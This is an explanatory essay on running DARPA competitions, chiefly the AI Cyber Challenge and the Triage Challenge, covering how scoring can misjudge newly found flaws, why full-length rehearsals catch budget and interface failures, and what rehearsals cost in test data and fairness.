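In the robot competition, earlier results roughly predicted the final ones. The team DART had come first in both earlier competitions, while RoboScout had come third and then second. In the final, RoboScout came first and DART second, and DARPA awarded them $1.5 million and $500,000 respectively.

In the data competition, by contrast, Disruptors won $1 million and OCA-SENTINEL won $300,000, and neither name appears in the score tables for 2024 or 2025. They may be new teams or old ones with new names. The tasks had also changed, so experience with the earlier ones may have helped less. DARPA announced the winners and their prizes without scores, so there is no public way to compare the workshop results with the final ones. The earlier competitions are a poor substitute because they took place a year or more before and used different rules.

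### Planted flaws and real ones in the AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software. *DARPA Publishes Scoring System for AI Cyber Challenge Final Round* (Smith, 2025) reports that DARPA released the scoring system for the final in March 2025, and that the final would include both real-world flaws and synthetic ones introduced on purpose.

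Publishing the scoring rules lets teams work out what to aim for, such as whether a quick repair is worth more than a careful one. It can't show whether the scoring software applies the rules correctly, which is difficult here. A good system may find a genuine flaw that nobody knew about, and software that only checks a list of the planted flaws would mark the discovery as a false alarm. A repair can also remove a flaw but break another feature that the organisers forgot to test.

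An evaluator can look for these errors without revealing any of the scored flaws by running the teams' real systems on software that will not appear in the final. The rehearsal should be as long as the final because such systems can run out of money. Suppose a system has $10,000 to spend on calls to a language model during a test with 20 software projects. If it spends $900 on each project, it will do well in a two-project rehearsal but stop during the twelfth project of the final. The evaluator could get a similar warning from a shorter rehearsal by cutting the allowance in proportion, to $1,000 for two projects.

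### What a rehearsal costs

A realistic rehearsal uses up test material. For a data competition, the loss can be small. If an evaluator has 500 hidden patients and uses 100 of them in a rehearsal, the margin of error on an 80% success rate grows from about 3.5 percentage points to 3.9. But an evaluator with three physical disaster courses would lose a third of its test by using one for a rehearsal.

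The risk of reusing rehearsal patients in the final depends on what teams get back. After each Triage Challenge event, teams receive a log of their program's answers. The log can include embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the patient inside the model and can preserve much of the original data. DARPA requires embeddings from the teams it funds. DARPA reduces the risk by forbidding teams to save patient data in their own log files and making them work inside a closed part of Amazon's cloud, but using new patients in the final would remove most of the risk.

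A rehearsal also shows teams the scale and pace of the test. In the Triage Challenge, the test software reports how many patients and how much running time remain after every valid answer, and a program can save these figures for its team. This does little harm, because a program with time to spare can only use it to compute for longer. Reporting the number of games left would do more harm in a test like the Monopoly tournaments, where it could help an agent guess when the rules would change.

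Rehearsals favour teams that can react quickly. A team with ten engineers can rewrite a slow program in 15 weeks, while two students with exams in June may only manage to fix the crashes. But without an official rehearsal, richer teams would still run private ones. In the Triage Challenge, DARPA barred self-funded teams from collecting data on people except at its own events, whereas the teams it funded could ask for permission. A self-funded robot team therefore depended on DARPA's workshops to practise measuring the breathing of live actors, and cancelling the rehearsal would have made the contest less fair to such teams.

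Despite these drawbacks, a rehearsal can prevent damaging failures in the scored event. Suppose nine teams enter and each has a 15% chance of a fault unrelated to its ability. There is then a 77% chance that at least one result is meaningless, and a 15% chance that the best team is affected. If a rehearsal cuts each team's risk to 5%, those figures fall to 37% and 5%. When a million-dollar prize or a decision about which system to develop further depends on the results, it seems well worth using a hundred patients for a rehearsal.

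A rehearsal helps less if the evaluator keeps changing the setup afterwards. A new time limit or a missing field can break a program that passed the rehearsal. Teams could use DARPA's qualification run to catch problems from the July changes only if they ran it after the new version came out. An evaluator that has to change the interface late should ask every team for one more short run, on public data, before the deadline.
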